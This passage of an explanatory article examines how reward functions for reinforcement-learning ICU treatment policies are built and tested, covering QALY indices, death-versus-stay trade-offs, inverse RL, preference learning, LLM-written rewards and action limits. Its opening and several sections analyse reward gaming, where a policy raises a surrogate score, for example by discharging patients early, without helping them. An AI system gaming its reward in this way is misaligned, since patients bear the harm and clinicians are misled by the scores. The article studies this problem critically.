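But they used the index to judge a programme that other people had designed. A reinforcement-learning algorithm searches for treatments that raise the index, including those that raise it without improving the patient's outcome. Suppose the model subtracts 0.1 QALYs for each day in the ICU because sicker patients stay longer, although the days themselves do no harm. A policy that discharges everyone two days earlier then raises predicted QALYs by 0.2 per patient without raising actual QALYs, so the algorithm is again rewarded for shortening stays.

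Leaving out measurements that staff can change directly, such as length of stay and discharge destination, removes that loophole but makes predictions less accurate. It doesn't help with blood oxygen, which reflects the patient's condition but also responds to the ventilator. Before training on an index, researchers could check it against old trials and reject it if it would have favoured the large breaths in the ARDS Network trial.

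### Keeping survival and length of stay apart

Any reward that adds up deaths and days, as the Amsterdam table does, contains an exchange rate between them. Researchers can make that choice visible by training several policies and reporting deaths and length of stay separately. Here are four invented ones:

| Policy | Deaths per 100 patients | Mean ICU stay (days) |
|---|---|---|
| W | 19 | 14 |
| X | 20 | 11 |
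| Y | 20 | 12 |
| Z | 22 | 9 |

Nobody has a reason to choose Y, because X has the same number of deaths and shorter stays. Per 100 patients, moving from X to Z saves 200 ICU days but leads to two more deaths, or one death for every 100 days saved. Moving from X to W prevents one death but adds 300 ICU days. Someone who chooses X therefore values a life at between 100 and 300 ICU days, and a doctor who thinks that is far too low should choose W.

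Alternatively, researchers can set a limit on mortality and then look for the shortest stays within it:

$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[L] \quad\text{subject to}\quad P(\text{death within 90 days}) \le m$$

where $L$ is length of stay and $m$ is the limit. A common way to solve this is to minimise $\mathbb{E}[L] + \lambda\,(P(\text{death}) - m)$, raising λ while the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it when there is room to spare. λ is again an exchange rate, in ICU days per death, but the algorithm calculates it from the limit. With a limit of 20%, the answer among the four policies is X.

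Researchers can only enforce such a limit as precisely as they can measure mortality. If a quarter of the patients in the Amsterdam test set died, the uncertainty would be almost 5 percentage points either way, even if every record matched the policy. A policy can also meet a limit on average mortality while raising mortality in one group. If mortality is 10% among younger patients and 30% among equally many older ones, a policy that changes these figures to 5% and 35% still meets a limit of 20%. Separate limits for each group would prevent this but require more patients.

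Death counts and ICU days also don't measure health after discharge. A policy that discharged patients like A early, in patient B's condition, would shorten stays without increasing deaths in the first 90 days. Reporting a third figure, such as the share of patients alive and at home after 90 days, would reveal some of that harm.

Roggeveen and colleagues propose that doctors and patients choose among the policies together. A hospital could train a set of models in advance, but many ventilated patients cannot take part in the choice, so doctors would have to consult them before sedation or consult their families instead.

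The proposal makes good sense for trade-offs within one patient's life, such as a higher risk of death against a better chance of independence. It works less well for ICU days, because much of the burden of a long stay falls on the hospital and on the next patient who needs the bed. Hospitals and the public have a legitimate say in how to weigh that burden, but it is hard to see why they should trade it against a patient's survival without telling her. Software developers make both kinds of trade-off when they write a single reward table, although they have no special authority over either.

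### Learning the reward from clinicians

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward that would explain what doctors did. Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, applied it to ventilated adults in MIMIC-III. Their policies decide whether a patient should be on the ventilator and which of four levels of the sedative propofol to give. With advice from clinicians in Pennsylvania, they wrote a reward that favors stable vital signs and successful removal from the ventilator and penalizes extra hours on it. They used the records only to learn the seven weights of the reward's parts.

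Yu and colleagues first tried a method that compared average totals under the doctors' care with those under a trial policy, but it did not converge. They attributed this to parts of the reward that depended on length of stay and on how often patients went on and off the ventilator. Shortages of ICU space and doctors' personal habits influence both, so the totals did not distinguish expert care from other care. These influences also make length of stay a weaker surrogate for recovery.

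They then used a Bayesian method, which assumes that doctors usually choose good actions but sometimes choose worse ones:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a,R)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a',R)}}$$

Here $Q^*$ is the value of an action under the best policy for reward $R$, and α sets how reliably doctors pick the better action. At α = 1, an action worth one point more than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. The method gives more probability to rewards that make the recorded decisions more likely. Yu and colleagues concluded that the doctors paid more attention to signs of stability, such as heart and breathing rates, than to oxygenation.

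That is informative about doctors, but it can't show that they were right. If doctors discharge patients early because beds are short, the method may infer that they value early discharge for its own sake. Several rewards can also explain the same decisions equally well. For instance, adding a term of the form γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward leaves the probabilities above unchanged. Yu and colleagues also excluded patients who were not successfully discharged from hospital, so their data contain little about what doctors would give up to prevent a death.

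*Preference learning* asks which of two patients had the better course, without assuming that the treatment was good. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, got these comparisons from the discharge summaries that doctors write anyway. They had a language model read the summaries and score each patient's course from 1 to 5:

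| Score | Course |
|---|---|
| 1 | Abrupt death that different care might have prevented |
| 2 | Death after a long or inevitable decline |
| 3 | Survival with severe lasting damage, or a move to hospice care |
| 4 | Partial recovery |
| 5 | Good recovery |

A neural network then learned a reward for each four-hour step from 25,370 ICU stays in MIMIC-IV. If $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the summed rewards of two patients, the model puts the probability that the first had the better course at $1/(1+e^{-(R_i-R_j)})$. If the first patient's sum is 2 points higher, this probability is 88%. Training adjusts the rewards until patients with better scores tend to have higher sums, and it gives a pair more weight if their scores are far apart and both summaries describe sepsis treatment well.

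On a sample of 150 summaries, the language model's agreement with three clinicians was 0.910, where 1 is perfect, close to the clinicians' agreement of 0.917 with one another. The learned reward correlated at 0.59 with a score for discharge destination, compared with 0.41 for a reward based only on survival. Shuffling the scores among patients nearly eliminated the correlations, so the training procedure alone had not produced them.

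The figure for discharge destination is less impressive than it looks because the summaries included the destination. The language model also received the length of the ICU stay and an organ-failure score, with instructions to treat them only as context, so the new reward may retain much of the old one. Patient A would probably score 5 and patient B 4, since under the instructions a care facility alone doesn't justify a 3. This at least ranks A higher, unlike the Amsterdam table, but the one-point gap is the same as the gap between an inevitable death and a discharge to hospice care.

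Tan and colleagues also kept only the last ICU stay of each hospital admission. If a patient left the ICU too soon and came back, the earlier stay is missing from the data, so the reward does not reflect the failed discharge.

Tan and colleagues tested whether patients did better when their doctors' treatment was closer to what the policy recommends, after adjusting for age, other illnesses and severity. The association with deaths was about as strong as for policies trained on survival. The association with days without organ support in the first week was stronger than for any other reward they tried. The same pattern appeared, more weakly, in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam. The study measured no outcomes after hospital discharge, and Tan and colleagues say that the associations do not establish cause.

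VentPilot (Lee and colleagues, *Journal of Intensive Care*, 1 October 2026) uses intensivists' preferences to recommend ventilator settings. Azra Bihorac, whose own group works on such methods, reports the results in a Nonalgorithmic commentary, *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026). The researchers developed the system on 3,002 adults and tested it on the records of 283 others in Seoul and 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic. Patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at Mayo.

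Those differences are suspiciously large. Ventilating patients with small breaths clearly saves lives, yet it added only 2 ventilator-free days in the ARDS Network trial. Bihorac points out that doctors may agree with an algorithm more often when a patient is easier to manage. VentPilot also scored higher than the doctors in a separate estimate from past records, but that score was measured in the study's own reward.

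Whether such preferences serve patients depends partly on how well intensivists know patients' later outcomes. Most hear little about patients after they leave the ICU. In a study published in 2017, Detsky and colleagues asked doctors in five American ICUs to predict how 303 patients would be after six months. The doctors predicted death 5.9 times as often for patients who died as for those who lived, but predicted cognitive problems only 2.4 times as often for patients who later had them as for those who did not. These figures give little reason to expect a reward based on doctors' judgement to capture later quality of life, although a doctor can prefer the right treatment without predicting every patient's future. Doctors who first saw follow-up data on similar patients might give more useful preferences.

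### Rewards written by a language model

Xu and colleagues' system, medR, has a language model write the reward as computer code. The model receives statistics on each measurement, including how often it is missing and how strongly it correlates with death, and selects the important ones by repeated votes. Clinicians check the selection. The model then writes many candidate rewards of the form

$$R = \bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}, t+1) - \Phi(s_t, t)\bigr] - \lambda\, C(a_t) \qquad \Phi(s_t,t) = \delta(t)\,H_t$$

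where $H_t$ is a health score, $\delta(t)$ shrinks as the stay gets longer, and $C(a_t)$ is a cost for intensive treatment. The reward has three components. *Survival* means closeness to normal vital signs and laboratory values, *confidence* reduces the credit for measurements that are hours old, and *competence* is the treatment cost. The reward contains no points for being alive at the end.

Xu and colleagues included $\delta(t)$ to prevent needlessly long stays. Over a stay of $T$ steps, the health values in between cancel, as in the general safeguard described at the start, and the first part of the reward adds up to

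$$\gamma^T \delta(T)\, H_T - \delta(0)\,H_0$$

Apart from treatment costs, a policy can therefore affect only the first term, which gives less weight to health at the end of a longer stay. Suppose γ is 1 and δ halves every five days. A patient who leaves on day 10 with a health score of 90 then has a final value of 22.5, while one who leaves on day 2 with a score of 60 has a final value of about 45. These numbers are invented, but any steep decay has this effect. If the health score cannot be negative, a patient who recovers after a very long stay has a final value close to zero, much like one who dies.

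Xu and colleagues choose among the candidate rewards by calculating how strongly each one's total correlates with three measures for the same patients. One measure combines survival with the share of time that the organ-failure score stays close to its value on admission. As printed, its formula counts improvement the same way as deterioration, so if a patient arrives with severe organ failure and recovers, the hours in which she is well lower her result. The other two measures concern how recent the measurements are and how much health improves for a given amount of treatment.

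They then discard every candidate that another one matches or beats on all three correlations, and pick the remaining candidate closest to an ideal point. This avoids explicit weights, but measuring distance to that point still requires deciding how much a difference in one correlation counts relative to a difference in another.

The selected ventilation reward had a correlation of 0.69 with the survival measure, which is itself a surrogate. If that measure had a correlation of 0.5 with QALYs, the correlation between the reward and QALYs could be anywhere from −0.28 to 0.97. It would probably be positive, but two moderate correlations do not guarantee that.

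Xu and colleagues report scores 77.3% better than the clinicians' for sepsis, 66.7% for ventilation and 60.3% for dialysis. They calculated these scores from past records, using a reward written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1, and not used in training. This is a better test than scoring a policy on the reward it was trained on, although rewards written by two language models may contain the same mistakes about good care.

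The percentage improvements mean little because they depend on where the reward scale puts zero. For sepsis, the clinicians scored −54.50 and the policy −12.37. Adding 60 points to every patient's total would leave all patients and policies in the same order but raise the improvement from 77% to 766%. For dialysis, a policy trained on a plain reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death scored −34.95, almost the same as medR's −34.73. medR's advantage over simpler rewards was clearer for sepsis and ventilation, but none of the scores is measured in lives or years of life.

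### Limits on what the policy may recommend

A hospital that has only a doubtful reward can still restrict which actions the policy recommends. Roggeveen and colleagues use a rule they call "king-knight", which lets the policy move PEEP and oxygen by at most one band at a time. From any ventilator setting, the policy can therefore recommend at most nine of the sixteen combinations, including no change. If the patient is not on the ventilator, the policy can recommend any action.

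The restriction rules out sudden jumps, which can be dangerous for an unstable patient, even when the patient needs one. If someone on low pressure and little oxygen suddenly gets much worse, the policy can't recommend a large increase at once. Roggeveen and colleagues accept that the doctor's decision may be better in that case.

How much protection this gives depends on how often the policy departs from normal care. If it does so in a share ε of hours, the chance that a stay of $T$ hours contains at least one departure is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^T$. If no patient can lose more than 6 QALYs, the average loss is at most

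$$6\,\bigl(1-(1-\varepsilon)^T\bigr)$$

For a 300-hour stay, a departure rate of one hour in 100 limits the loss to 5.7 QALYs, which is barely a restriction. A rate of one in 1,000 limits it to 1.6, and one in 10,000 to 0.2. Real losses would normally be far smaller, because most single changes do little harm. But a rule about each hour guarantees little about a whole stay, as the insulin experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues also suggest.

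Restricting a policy's use reduces its benefits along with its harms. Suppose a hospital follows a policy for a randomly chosen tenth of its patients. If full use would raise or lower outcomes by an average of 0.3 QALYs per patient, restricted use changes the average by only 0.03 in the same direction. Restriction is therefore most useful while researchers collect follow-up data that they could use to determine whether the policy helps or harms patients.
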